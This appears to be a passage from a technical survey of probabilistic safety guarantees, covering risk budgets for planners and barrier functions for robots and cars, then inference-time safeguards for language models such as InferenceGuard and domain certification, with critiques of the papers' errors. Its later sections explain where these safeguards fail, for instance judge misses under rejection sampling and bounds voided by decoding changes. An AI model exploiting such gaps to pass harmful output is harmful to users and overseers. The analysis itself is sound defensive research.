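A check at sampled states proves nothing about the states in between. For the walker with a wall, a check of $(2/3)^x$ that missed only the position at the wall would certify a 1.73 percent chance of ever falling, although the walker is certain to fall. A training loss of zero is no better evidence, because training uses only some of the states and estimates the averages from samples. A reviewer needs the grid spacing, the Lipschitz constants and the smallest margin over all grid points to judge whether a check also covers the states between grid points.

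A check that was meant to be complete can also miss cells. A program may skip a cell only if $V$ is above $1/\varepsilon$ throughout it, not just at its corners. The theorem of Žikelić and colleagues accounts for this, but their printed pseudocode ignores failures at corners inside the target or above that level, even where the proof for neighbouring states depends on those corners. The theorem also assumes that the system never leaves the grid. The printed equations of their linear system don't ensure this, since full control can move the first coordinate by 0.45 in one step, from 1.3 past the unsafe strip between 1.4 and 1.5. The verifier has to show that the trained policy never leaves the grid, or count leaving it as a failure.

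Errors in the averages are harder to see. One formula in the appendix of the same paper weights each noise cell by its volume, although the main text correctly describes weighting by probability. For noise spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the appendix formula gives a tenth of the correct bound. Bacci and Parker's printed formula for an action's highest probability subtracts the other actions' lowest scores from 1. If the action's highest score is 1 and its only rival's lowest score is −2, the correct limit is 95 percent, but the printed formula gives 12 percent. Both errors may be misprints, but an engineer who programs from the printed formulas would copy them. Rounding can cause similar errors, since a fall of $2\cdot10^{-14}$ disappears in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use.

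Finally, the policy in use may not be the one that the program checked. Someone may have trained it further, rounded its weights to save memory or changed its temperature. If the action probabilities shift by at most $\eta$ in total, the expected next value of $V$ rises by at most $\eta G$, so the certificate still holds if every state has at least that much spare margin. With $G=2$ and a spare margin of 0.02 at every state, the proof allows a shift of up to one percentage point. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 moves a probability of 60 percent to 61.1 percent, which exceeds that limit.

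## Keeping one episode within its risk budget

The certificates so far bound the risk of an existing policy. A planner instead starts with a risk budget for the episode, which the operator usually sets as a share of a budget for the whole deployment, and must choose actions that stay within it. Suppose the budget is a 1 percent chance of any violation in 100 steps. The planner can seldom calculate the joint probability for 100 dependent steps, so it gives each step its own risk limit.

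### Splitting the budget over the steps

The probability of any violation in an episode is at most the sum of the probabilities for its steps. This is a case of Boole's inequality, which holds for any list of events, however they depend on each other. If the limits $\delta_t$ for the steps add up to no more than the budget $\Delta$, then

$$\Pr(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\le T)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\ \le\ \Delta.$$

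Splitting a 1 percent risk budget equally over 100 steps allows each step a 0.01 percent chance of violation. If every step uses its full limit and the violations are independent, the probability of at least one violation in the episode is $1-0.9999^{100}$, or 0.995 percent, so the split uses almost the whole budget. If the violations always occur together, that probability is only 0.01 percent, and the limits are 100 times stricter than necessary.

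Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be close to the efficient case, because a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at others. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) are less optimistic in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*. They point out that Boole's inequality ignores correlation over time, which arises, for example, when a drone carries a load of unknown mass, and that finer time steps can leave the planner with no feasible plan.

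The length of the step largely decides who is right. If a vehicle's position error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a limit of $\delta$ on the probability of hitting a wall requires a safety margin of

$$m(\delta)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With a budget of 1 percent split equally, the margin is $3.72\sigma$ for 100 steps, $4.75\sigma$ for 10,000 and $5.61\sigma$ for a million, even if all three describe the same flight. If the error stays the same throughout the flight, $2.33\sigma$ is enough. Very coarse steps cause a different problem. One path that Ono and colleagues computed appears to cut across an obstacle, because their planner checks the position only at the steps and not in between.

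Lew and colleagues avoid the split by simulating whole trajectories and looking at the worst moment of each. They require the average of these worst moments, taken over the worst 1 percent of trajectories, to be within the safe limit. This is stricter than a 1 percent limit on violations but easier to optimise. The plans approach the best one as the number of simulations grows, but with a limited number the constraint holds only approximately.

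### Spending risk where it buys most

An equal split is rarely the best one. In 2008, Ono and Williams introduced risk allocation, which lets the planner choose the limits $\delta_t$ together with the path. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car that must not hit the wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

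The exchange is favourable because the margin changes slowly with the risk. If the planner gives half of the 1 percent budget to one corner step and spreads the rest over the other 99 steps, the corner margin shrinks from $3.72\sigma$ to $2.58\sigma$, while the other margins grow only to $3.89\sigma$.

Ono and colleagues tested this on a vehicle that had to cross a unit square in ten steps and avoid a square obstacle with sides of 0.6. The risk budget was 1 percent. They placed the obstacle at random 100 times and estimated each plan's violation probability from a million simulations. They also measured control effort.

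| Method | Average violation probability | Average cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised allocation | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
| Equal allocation | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Plan fitted to 100 sampled disturbances | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

Optimised allocation used nearly the whole budget and had a lower cost than equal allocation in all 100 cases, by 8 percent on average. Equal allocation used about a fiftieth of the budget, probably because the vehicle was near the obstacle at only a few steps and the risk allotted to the other steps went unused. The third method had the lowest cost only because its plans broke the limit.

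They also tried replacing the budget with a penalty for hitting the obstacle, in a simplified version of the task. With a penalty of 10, the violation probability ranged from 9.6 to 100 percent, depending on where the obstacle was. With a penalty of 100, it still ranged from 0.9 to 12 percent. The risk the planner takes under a fixed penalty therefore depends on the scene.

Reallocating a risk budget among steps does not always use it up. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) uses 120 recorded tasks to set margins around a predicted path. It divides a budget of 22 percent over four steps in three different ways. Each division changed which steps had wide margins, but the average probability of leaving the margins was near 6 percent each time.

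### Replanning without renewing the budget

Most controllers plan a few steps ahead, take only the first step, observe the result and plan again, which engineers call receding-horizon control. This can exceed the episode's risk budget even when every plan stays within its share. Suppose the budget is still 1 percent for 100 steps, and each ten-step plan gets a proportional share of 0.1 percent. A plan can assign all of that risk to its first step and none to the other nine. The controller takes the risky step, discards the rest of the plan and gets a new 0.1 percent. If this happens at all 100 replans, the violation probability is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5 percent.

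*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a planner that starts with a full risk budget each time it replans can exceed that budget by a factor approaching the number of steps in each plan. In the paper's example, a car faces two sharp curves with a budget of 10 percent, and taking either curve fast has a 10 percent chance of a crash. The planner first plans to take the first curve fast and the second slowly. If the car survives the first curve, the planner starts again with a full budget and takes the second one fast too. The total risk is $0.1+0.9\cdot0.1$, or 19 percent.

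The remedy is to carry the remaining budget forward. Let $b_t$ be the budget left at step $t$, and $p_t$ the probability of a violation at the next step, given everything the controller has observed. The new budget has to satisfy

$$p_t+(1-p_t)\,b_{t+1}\ \le\ b_t.$$

If the controller sets the remaining budget to 1 when a violation happens, and the budget is a supermartingale, then by Ville's inequality the violation probability for the episode is at most $b_0$. Subtracting each step's risk, $b_{t+1}=b_t-p_t$, keeps the budget a supermartingale. The most generous rule that does so is $b_{t+1}=(b_t-p_t)/(1-p_t)$, which leaves only slightly more budget when the risks are small. If the controller leaves the budget unchanged after a risky step, the budget is no longer a supermartingale.

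With a sampling policy, the controller must also not restore any of the risk budget when the sampled action turns out to be the safe one. The earlier coin toss between a fast route with a 2 percent risk and a safe slow one uses up a 1 percent budget, whichever route it picks. If the controller restores that 1 percent whenever the coin picks the slow route, and then tosses again for a second stretch of the same kind, the total risk is 1.5 percent.

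Huang and colleagues' planner subtracts the risk of each action from its budget, including the risk of an emergency stop immediately afterward. When it finds no plan within the remaining budget, it makes that stop. Their definition does not count a collision with a stationary vehicle as a violation, so the planner can always fall back on stopping.

Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters with another vehicle turning left at a junction, with a risk budget of 1 percent. Their planner collided in 1.0 percent of the runs. A planner that never replanned collided in 0.7 percent, but its cost was about 3 percent higher. A planner that renewed its budget every second collided in only 0.1 percent, because the scene contains a single risky event. The test therefore did not reproduce the failure that the proof describes. A fourth planner, which made optimistic assumptions about what it would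 observe later, collided in 1.5 percent. Huang and colleagues count this as a breach of the budget, but the evidence is weak, since a planner with a true rate of 1 percent would collide 15 or more times in about 8 percent of such tests.

The planner can also add a fixed allowance to the budget at every step, so the permitted risk grows over time. In a demonstration on a real truck with virtual obstacles, the budget started at one in 100,000 and the allowance was one in a million. The truck replanned 20 times a second. If the planner added the allowance at each replan, as the printed algorithm prescribes, the bound on risk reaches 7.2 percent after an hour.

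Recent planners still renew the risk budget at each replan. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), Marques Barbosa and Löfberg describe a planner that chooses the risk limits together with one of 125 feedback rules. The limits for the next ten steps must add up to at most 15 percent, and each constraint must hold with a Gaussian margin like $m(\delta)$. In simulated path planning, a heavier weight on risk gave longer paths that kept farther from the obstacle. With an obstacle present, their fastest formulation took 0.35 seconds per plan, compared with 224 seconds for trying every feedback rule.

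Marques Barbosa and Löfberg report no violation rate, so these results give little evidence of how cautious the method is over a whole run. Their approximations make each margin slightly too wide, but the 15 percent limit applies to each plan separately. If ten successive plans each used the full 15 percent on their first step, the risk of at least one violation would be 80 percent. The printed constraints also apply each step's limit separately to all four walls of the permitted region, so Boole's inequality guarantees only that a single plan's risk is at most 60 percent, not 15. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg also don't show that the planner will always find a feasible plan at the next step, which Huang and colleagues ensure with the emergency stop.

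### Barrier conditions with a risk per step

A controller can avoid long plans altogether if it keeps the risk of every single step low. Let $h$ be a function of the state that is nonnegative exactly in the safe region. Mestres, Werner and colleagues call $h$ a probabilistic control barrier function if every safe state $s$ has an action for which

$$\Pr\big(h(s_{t+1})\ge\alpha h(s)\mid s_t=s\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

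with a fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This is a conditional limit per step, so an episode of $T$ steps is safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^T$. In effect the budget is split equally, and the controller cannot save up unused risk for a difficult moment. A safety filter enforces the condition by changing the controller's preferred action as little as possible.

The condition is hard to check without knowing the distribution of the disturbances. One version uses only the mean and variance of $h(s_{t+1})-\alpha h(s)$ and requires the mean to be at least $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations above zero. For $\delta=0.1$ that is 3 standard deviations, whereas 1.28 would be enough if the quantity were Gaussian. For a budget of 1 percent over 20 steps, $\delta$ is about 0.05 percent, and the requirement rises to 45 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for a Gaussian.

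Such caution can leave the filter with no permitted action. In the corridor simulations with the four-legged robot, where $\delta$ was 0.1, the most cautious version, which uses the mean and an upper limit on $h$, failed in this way once the sideways noise per step reached 3 percent of the corridor's width. A version that requires the condition to hold for each of 113 sampled disturbances did not fail this way until the noise reached 21 percent. Mestres, Werner and colleagues also tried a filter on a real robot crossing a slippery, slanted ramp. With the filter, the robot succeeded in four of five runs, which are too few to test a probability bound. Without a filter, or with one that ignored the disturbances, it consistently left the safe region.

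*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) applies the condition to a car that follows another. The method uses sampled accelerations of the lead car to compute a level of braking that the lead car exceeds with probability at most $\delta$ per step. The filter then limits the following car's acceleration so that the barrier condition holds even if the lead car brakes at that level. On average, the filter permitted 5.90 m/s² more acceleration than one designed for the worst case.

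Of 10,000 simulated trials, 99.97 percent met the safety criterion, well above the required confidence of 85 percent. Each trial used a new dataset and passed if a large enough share of its stretches of driving stayed safe over the horizon. The method is therefore still very cautious, partly because the proof divides the permitted error in confidence by the number of steps. This division is unnecessary in the cruise-control case because the filter uses the same braking level throughout. A dataset is then good enough for all the steps or for none, so errors at different steps coincide.

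The allowance for limited data also requires many samples, more than $\ln(1/\beta)/(2\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is the risk allowed per step and $1-\beta$ is the confidence per step. With $\beta=0.01$ and a risk budget of 1 percent over 20 steps, $\delta$ is 0.0005 and this comes to about 9 million samples. Taking the hardest braking among about 9,200 independent samples gives the same guarantee, because the probability that all $N$ samples miss the worst share $\delta$ of the distribution is $(1-\delta)^N$, which is about 0.01 for $N=9{,}200$.

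Lee and colleagues assume that the lead car's acceleration is independent from one step to the next, although real drivers brake for several steps in a row. A bound counted from the start of the episode does not need this assumption. By Boole's inequality, if each acceleration has the same distribution as the samples, the lead car exceeds the braking level at some point in $T$ steps with probability at most $T\delta$.

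Risk may also need to be split within a step. The filter in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) divides each step's risk among several tolerances, using a simple method that, according to the paper, may be unnecessarily cautious.

### Budgets of accumulated cost

A budget can also limit a quantity that builds up during the episode, such as the seconds a drone spends in a no-fly zone. A drone allowed 20 seconds there uses up only the time it actually spends, whereas a drone that flies through a gap with a 0.4 percent risk of collision uses 0.4 percentage points of its risk budget even if it gets through untouched. The controller can measure how much of the time allowance remains, but it has to calculate the remaining risk budget from a model. If the model is wrong, that calculation is wrong too, and an uneventful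 flight won't reveal the error.

In Sauté reinforcement learning, Sootla and colleagues track the remaining cost allowance as a number $z_t$ in the policy's state. It starts at the limit $B$ and changes at each step according to

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $c$ is the cost and $\gamma$ its discount factor. The division by $\gamma$ expresses the allowance in terms of the next step's costs, so the same rule applies at every step. With a limit of 10 and $\gamma=0.9$, for example, a first cost of 3 leaves an allowance of 7.8, and a second cost of 4 leaves 4.2. Because costs are never negative, an allowance that has fallen below zero can never recover. The limit on the total is therefore equivalent to requiring $z_t\ge0$ at every step.

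Training then needs no separate constraint. The policy minimises its ordinary task cost while $z_t\ge0$ and receives a penalty at every step once $z_t$ is negative. Any standard training algorithm can solve this problem. Sootla and colleagues also train one policy for many limits by varying the starting value of $z$.

Training has to use a finite penalty, so a policy may still gain by risking the limit. Suppose a shortcut saves 5 units of task cost and has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit. A penalty of 100 would not deter the policy, since the expected penalty is only 1. The penalty would have to exceed 500, or 50,000 if the chance were 1 in 10,000. An infinite penalty does not help if every available policy can exceed the limit, as may happen when a policy samples its actions from a Gaussian distribution. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so training cannot rank them.

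If each action's cost is known in advance and a zero-cost action is always available, the controller can enforce the limit directly. Before sampling, it removes from the policy's support every action whose cost exceeds the remaining allowance $z_t$. The allowance then never falls below zero on any run, whatever penalty the designer used in training.

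## Guarantees for text and plans drawn from a generative model

A controller can remove harmful actions from a policy's support only if the harm from each action is known in advance. A language model samples each action from tens of thousands of tokens, and a single token rarely does harm on its own.

### Text generation as a control problem

Most of the terms of control theory carry over directly to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The episode ends at an end marker or a length limit. This system is simpler than a car or a drone in that its transition has no noise and no unknown constants. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy, and the operator can compute the exact probability of any text.

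However, the cell-by-cell checks that work for a pendulum do not work for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{601}$ texts of 128 tokens, which is too many for any grid to cover. Changing one word can also turn a harmless text into a harmful one, so checking one text reveals little about its neighbours.

It is also hard to say which texts are unsafe, because harm depends on what a text means and what its readers do with it. A table of lethal drug doses can help a nurse avoid a mistake or help someone commit a murder, and the state doesn't include the reader. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the unsafe set as whatever a judge flags. The judge can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator.

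These guarantees also require that a harmful text remain harmful whatever follows it. But judgements of harm can change as a text continues. "You should stop taking your insulin" is dangerous advice, unless the sentence continues "is something no doctor would tell you". An issuer can meet the requirement by judging only finished responses, or by counting a response as a failure if the judge flags it at any point in the text.

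A bound on flagged texts is a bound on harm only after the issuer adds the judge's misses:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful})\ \le\ \Pr(\text{flagged})+\Pr(\text{harmful but not flagged}).$$

The last term can be large if the system uses the same judge to filter its responses. Suppose a classifier misses 5 percent of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, and the system draws again until a response passes. If 30 percent of the raw responses to a prompt are harmful, 2.1 percent of those that pass are harmful. If 99 percent of the raw responses are harmful, that figure rises to 83 percent. In both cases the classifier would rate everything the user sees as safe.

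### Restricting the tokens

Softmax sampling gives every token a positive probability, so an unrestricted model can produce every text up to the length limit, including all the harmful ones. Operators often rule out some tokens at each step. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen $p$, such as 0.9. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

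These methods remove improbable tokens, regardless of their meaning. If a prompt makes a harmful continuation likely, the tokens in that continuation remain. Even with only two tokens left at each step, there are about $10^{30}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check. Rescaling also makes the surviving texts more probable, including the harmful ones. With $p=0.9$, it can multiply a text's probability by up to $1/0.9$ at each step, which compounds to a factor of about 38,000 over 100 tokens.

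In grammar-constrained decoding, a program finds the tokens that can still lead to a valid output, such as a correctly formed database query, and gives all others probability zero. The rule doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds for every prompt. The program has to look ahead, just as a drone's permitted moves have to shrink near a wall. Text that reaches its length limit with a bracket still open is invalid, so the program must also forbid any token that leaves too little room to finish.

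Restricting which tokens a model can sample can support a claim of safety on every run, but only about the form of the text. A grammar can ensure that a dose is a whole number of milligrams from 0 to 500, yet 500 milligrams of the wrong drug can kill. If the token for "poison" is banned, the model can still use synonyms, other languages, or smaller tokens that spell the same word. An operator can rule out a meaning this way only if someone can review every permitted text, for example a list of 200 approved replies. Even then, an approved reply may be the wrong answer to a particular question.

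### The theorem behind InferenceGuard

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present InferenceGuard in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. The method leaves the model and its vocabulary unchanged and searches for responses that a cost model rates as safe. A journal published the work in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, but the details and figures below are from the February 2025 preprint.

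The method treats each response as an episode of a constrained decision process. A safety cost model scores every partial text, and the discounted sum of these scores must stay within a budget $d$. As in Sauté reinforcement learning, the remaining budget is part of the state. A second model scores the finished response for helpfulness, and a more helpful response gets a lower task cost. If the response has used up its budget, the task cost is infinite.

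By the theorem, any optimal policy for this problem with a finite expected cost stays within the budget almost surely. If the policy produced even one over-budget text with positive probability, its expected cost would be infinite.

The theorem is correct, but its condition is demanding. An ordinary softmax policy gives every text some probability, so its expected cost is infinite whenever any over-budget text exists. The optimal policy must give all such texts zero probability. Appending a token is deterministic, so this policy doesn't need to sample. For each prompt, it can output the most helpful response that fits the budget, if there is one. The theorem therefore guarantees only that this response is safe, which is true by definition, and doesn't show how to find it.

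Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one". The two phrases mean different things, since a system that is safe with probability 0.999999 still fails about 1,000 times in a billion conversations.

Both phrases can be given a precise meaning here. Let $n$ be a finite penalty that replaces the infinite one, and let $c^*$ be the lowest task cost of any response within the budget, with $n>c^*$. A policy that exceeds the budget with probability $p$ has an expected cost of at least $c^*+p\,(n-c^*)$. If its expected cost is at most $\delta$ above the optimum $c^*$, then

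$$p\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{n-c^*}.$$

An exactly optimal policy has $\delta=0$ and never exceeds the budget, even with a finite penalty. If $\delta$ stays fixed at a positive value as $n$ grows, the probability of safety approaches one. But a real search may not keep $\delta$ fixed. A method that exceeds the budget in 9 percent of its responses is at least $0.09\,(n-c^*)$ away from the optimum, so a larger penalty only increases its shortfall.

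### From the theorem to a search

InferenceGuard replaces exact optimisation with beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel:

1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the unchanged model, at temperature 1.
2. Score each continuation for helpfulness, with a large penalty if its allowance is gone or a critic predicts that it will be.
3. If no continuation is acceptable, sample again, avoiding the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions.
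4. Keep the best quarter and repeat until the responses are complete, then return the best one.

The critic is a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the language model's internal state as input. One output predicts whether any allowance will remain at the end, and the other predicts the final task cost. A further theorem shows that a policy that uses only the internal state can be optimal if this state determines the costs and the next state exactly as the text does.

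The first output estimates the probability of ending in the unsafe set. That probability is the smallest possible supermartingale certificate, but no program checks the estimate over all texts, so it proves nothing. The estimate also applies to the base model rather than the policy in the theorem, because Ji and colleagues trained the critic on the base model's responses. A text from which the base model usually reaches the unsafe set may still have a safe continuation, and vice versa.

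Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for measuring the safety of responses. They used two 7-billion-parameter models: Alpaca, which has no safety training, and Beaver-v3, which has. The table gives the share of responses within the budget and the average helpfulness score. For best-of-N and beam search, it covers only the versions that track the remaining budget and shows the settings with the highest share of responses within budget.

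| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: helpfulness | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Best of several complete responses | 65.74% | 7.78 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
| Ordinary beam search | 61.79% | 8.69 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
| Token-by-token choice using the cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
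| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

This is a large improvement for a method that doesn't retrain the model, although it is slow. With the critic, a response took 71 seconds on Alpaca instead of 1.1, and 39 seconds on Beaver instead of 1.2. A response can also be safe by this measure and still be useless. One sample answer from the token-by-token method is a string of loosely connected words that breaks off before making a point.

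The Alpaca result also shows that the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the practical algorithm, since about 9 percent of the responses exceeded the budget. The 100 percent for Beaver is a test result and doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Even if the test used all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, a true failure rate of nearly 0.1 percent would be compatible with it at 95 percent confidence. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these figures measure how well the search keeps responses within the budget according to that model, but not how often the model fails to detect harm. Ji and colleagues defer work on prompts designed to break the safeguards.

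Like Sauté reinforcement learning, the theory assumes that safety costs are never negative. Yet most of the average costs in the results are negative, such as −2.94 for InferenceGuard with the critic on Beaver. Unless the implementation cuts off scores below zero, a response can exceed the budget partway through and drop back within it later. The rule printed in the paper also has a sign error, because it gives unsafe continuations a large positive score and then keeps the highest-scoring ones.

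At present, if the last round of sampling finds nothing acceptable, the algorithm continues with what it has. It could instead check the finished response and, if this was over budget, return a fixed refusal that the cost model rates as safe. This would guarantee that every response is within budget, however badly the critic or the search performed. On Alpaca, about 9 percent of the responses would become refusals. The remaining risk would come from the cost model's errors.

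*Safety Game* (2025) builds in such a fallback. For each prompt, the method takes a finite set of candidate answers that includes a safe default, estimates their helpfulness and risk, and solves a linear program that limits the risk relative to the default. The solution may be a random mix of answers, in which case the limit applies to the mix's average risk and not to each answer. *Safety Game* also credits InferenceGuard with almost-sure guarantees, without mentioning that they hold only for an exact optimum. By contrast, Chittepu (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describes the token-level version of a related method as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

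### Domain certification

InferenceGuard's experiments provide little evidence of how it would perform against a user who tries thousands of prompts to find one that produces an unsafe response. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that limits the probability of off-topic responses and holds for every prompt. It applies to systems with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions.

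The method uses a second, much smaller language model, the guide, trained only on text about the intended topic. The guide never sees the prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it. Let $L(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the main model answers prompt $x$ with the text $y$, and let $G(y)$ be the guide's probability for the same text. The system samples a response $y$ of $N$ tokens from the main model and accepts it only if

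$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\ \le\ kN,$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Otherwise it samples again, and after $T$ failed attempts it declines to answer. The probability that the combined system $M$ returns $y$ then satisfies

$$M(y\mid x)\ \le\ T\cdot2^{kN}\cdot G(y)\qquad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

To see why, take any text $y$. If $y$ fails the test for prompt $x$, the system never returns it. If $y$ passes, $L(y\mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, so the system draws $y$ with at most that probability in each of the $T$ attempts.

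Suppose $T=1$ and $k=5$, and the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic response a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then $G(y)=10^{-60}$, and the system returns this response with probability at most $2^{100}\cdot10^{-60}$, or about $10^{-30}$, even if an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model almost certain to produce it. If the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities is $1/32$ or more, the bound is at least 1 and restricts nothing, which is what the operator wants for on-topic responses.

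#### One response or all of them

The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic response separately. Suppose a system always answers off topic, choosing among $10^{12}$ equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of $10^{-12}$, so the system would satisfy a limit of $10^{-10}$ per response.

Adding up the bounds for all off-topic responses would limit their total probability, but Emde and colleagues explain that this is impractical because there are too many such responses and no precise description of them. Even if it were practical, the sum would include the factor $2^{kN}$. With $k=5$ and $N=20$, the sum would be below 1 percent only if the guide's own probability of producing an off-topic response of this length were less than about $10^{-32}$.

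A limit on the probability of each response in a set allows a higher total probability for the set, because the individual probabilities add up. Emde and colleagues overlook this in an example where an operator handles 10 requests per second and will tolerate one response from a given off-topic set per year. They recommend a limit of about $10^{-9}$ per response. At 315 million requests a year, each response in the set would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if the set has 1,000 responses, the limit allows an average of up to 315 off-topic responses a year.

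#### Test results

The experiments covered Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test the main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million. When Emde and colleagues set $k$ so that the rule rejected 10 percent of suitable responses, at least 95 percent of the off-topic test responses in each experiment had a bound below $10^{-10}$. The rule had to reject 15 percent of suitable responses to bring the bound for every off-topic response in the medical test set below $10^{-5}$ with a single attempt per prompt.

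Stricter limits lowered scores on a benchmark of medical questions. The unrestricted model scored 73.4 percent, compared with 66.7 percent under a limit of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7 percent under a limit of $10^{-10}$. To compute these scores, Emde and colleagues checked the model's short answer and, separately, whether the rule would accept the benchmark's own long answer. They did not measure the quality of the answers that a user of the combined system would receive.

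The method can keep a model on its topic, but it can't ensure good advice. The guide does not use the prompt, so it cannot check whether a response fits the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot that is allowed to answer "Once a year" when asked how often to file a tax report is also allowed to give that answer when asked how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite.

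The proof also requires $L(y\mid x)$ to be the probability that the deployed system draws $y$. Suppose the main model gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 0.5, the guide gives each $1/64$, and $k=5$. The response just passes the test, and its certified probability is $2^{100}\cdot64^{-20}=2^{-20}$, about one in a million. If an engineer makes the main model always choose the most likely token but leaves the test unchanged, the system may return this response every time. The bound stays valid only if the test uses the probabilities that apply after all changes to the temperature or the set of permitted tokens.

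### Generative planners for robots

A reader receives a language model's sampled text directly, whereas a robot still has to follow the path its planner samples. A diffusion or flow-matching planner outputs a list of future positions, called waypoints. In flow matching, the waypoints start at random positions, a network assigns each one a velocity, and the planner moves them at these velocities over an artificial sampling time from 0 to 1. The network imitates the paths it was trained on, but nothing prevents it from placing a waypoint inside an obstacle.

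*SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) combines flow matching with control barrier functions. The planner first runs the flow without interference to get a candidate path, then corrects that path, changing the velocities as little as a barrier condition allows. The method guarantees that the path reaches a safe set within a finite sampling time and stays there. The noisy intermediate paths of the first phase do not have to be safe.

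A standard condition shows how this can work. Let $h$ be a waypoint's distance from the edge of an obstacle, negative inside it, and let $\tau$ be the sampling time. While $h$ is negative, the correction enforces

$$\frac{dh}{d\tau}\ \ge\ c\,|h|^{\rho},\qquad c>0,\quad 0\le\rho<1.$$

A waypoint that starts at $h_0<0$ then leaves the obstacle within a sampling time of $|h_0|^{1-\rho}/\big(c(1-\rho)\big)$. With $c=2$ and $\rho=0.5$, a waypoint 0.4 metres inside the obstacle is outside it by $\tau\approx0.63$, before sampling ends. This guarantee holds for every draw of the noise, so it ensures safety on every run rather than only bounding the probability of safety. It requires that some correction always satisfies the condition and that the computer's steps in $\tau$ are small enough.

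This guarantee applies to the sampled plan. In the barrier condition, $\tau$ measures progress in computing the path, not time during execution. Extending the guarantee to the executed motion requires a separate argument about what happens between waypoints and how closely the robot follows the path.

Suppose neighbouring waypoints are at most $s$ apart, the planned path between them is straight, and the robot always stays within $r$ of the path. Every point on the path is within $s/2$ of a waypoint, so the robot avoids an obstacle if every waypoint is more than $r+s/2$ away from it. With waypoints 20 centimetres apart and a tracking error of at most 5 centimetres, a margin of just over 15 centimetres is enough.

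If the tracking error has no upper limit, the motion can have only a probability bound, even though the plan is safe on every run. For example, suppose the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the plan allows for 5 centimetres of error towards a wall. The error exceeds that allowance with a probability of 0.6 percent at any given moment. Over 50 waypoints, Boole's inequality shows only that the probability of exceeding it at least once is at most 31 percent.

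*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) aims to bring sampling and execution together. If every sampling step is also a movement of the robot, a barrier condition on the sampling can apply to the motion. The condition would then have to hold from the first step, because a robot cannot pass through an obstacle and correct its path afterwards.

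## Bounding a language model's failure rate by sampling

An issuer who cannot prove anything about a language model's responses can still sample them, count the failures and compute a bound on the failure rate. This requires no access to the model's weights. But the bound holds only with a stated confidence, and only for situations drawn the same way as those in the test.

### From a count of failures to a bound

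Suppose the issuer draws $n$ independent responses and a judge flags $k$ of them. The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, is the highest failure probability at which a count of $k$ or fewer would still have probability $\beta$. It is the solution $\bar p$ of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i}=\beta.$$

With confidence at least $1-\beta$, the true rate is no higher than $\bar p$. If the judge flags nothing, only the term $(1-\bar p)^n$ remains, so

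$$\bar p=1-\beta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n}.$$

At 95 percent confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so a test of $n$ responses with no failures gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. The table shows how many responses are needed to support several such bounds.

| Claimed failure rate | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence | No failures, 99.9% confidence |
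|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 688 |
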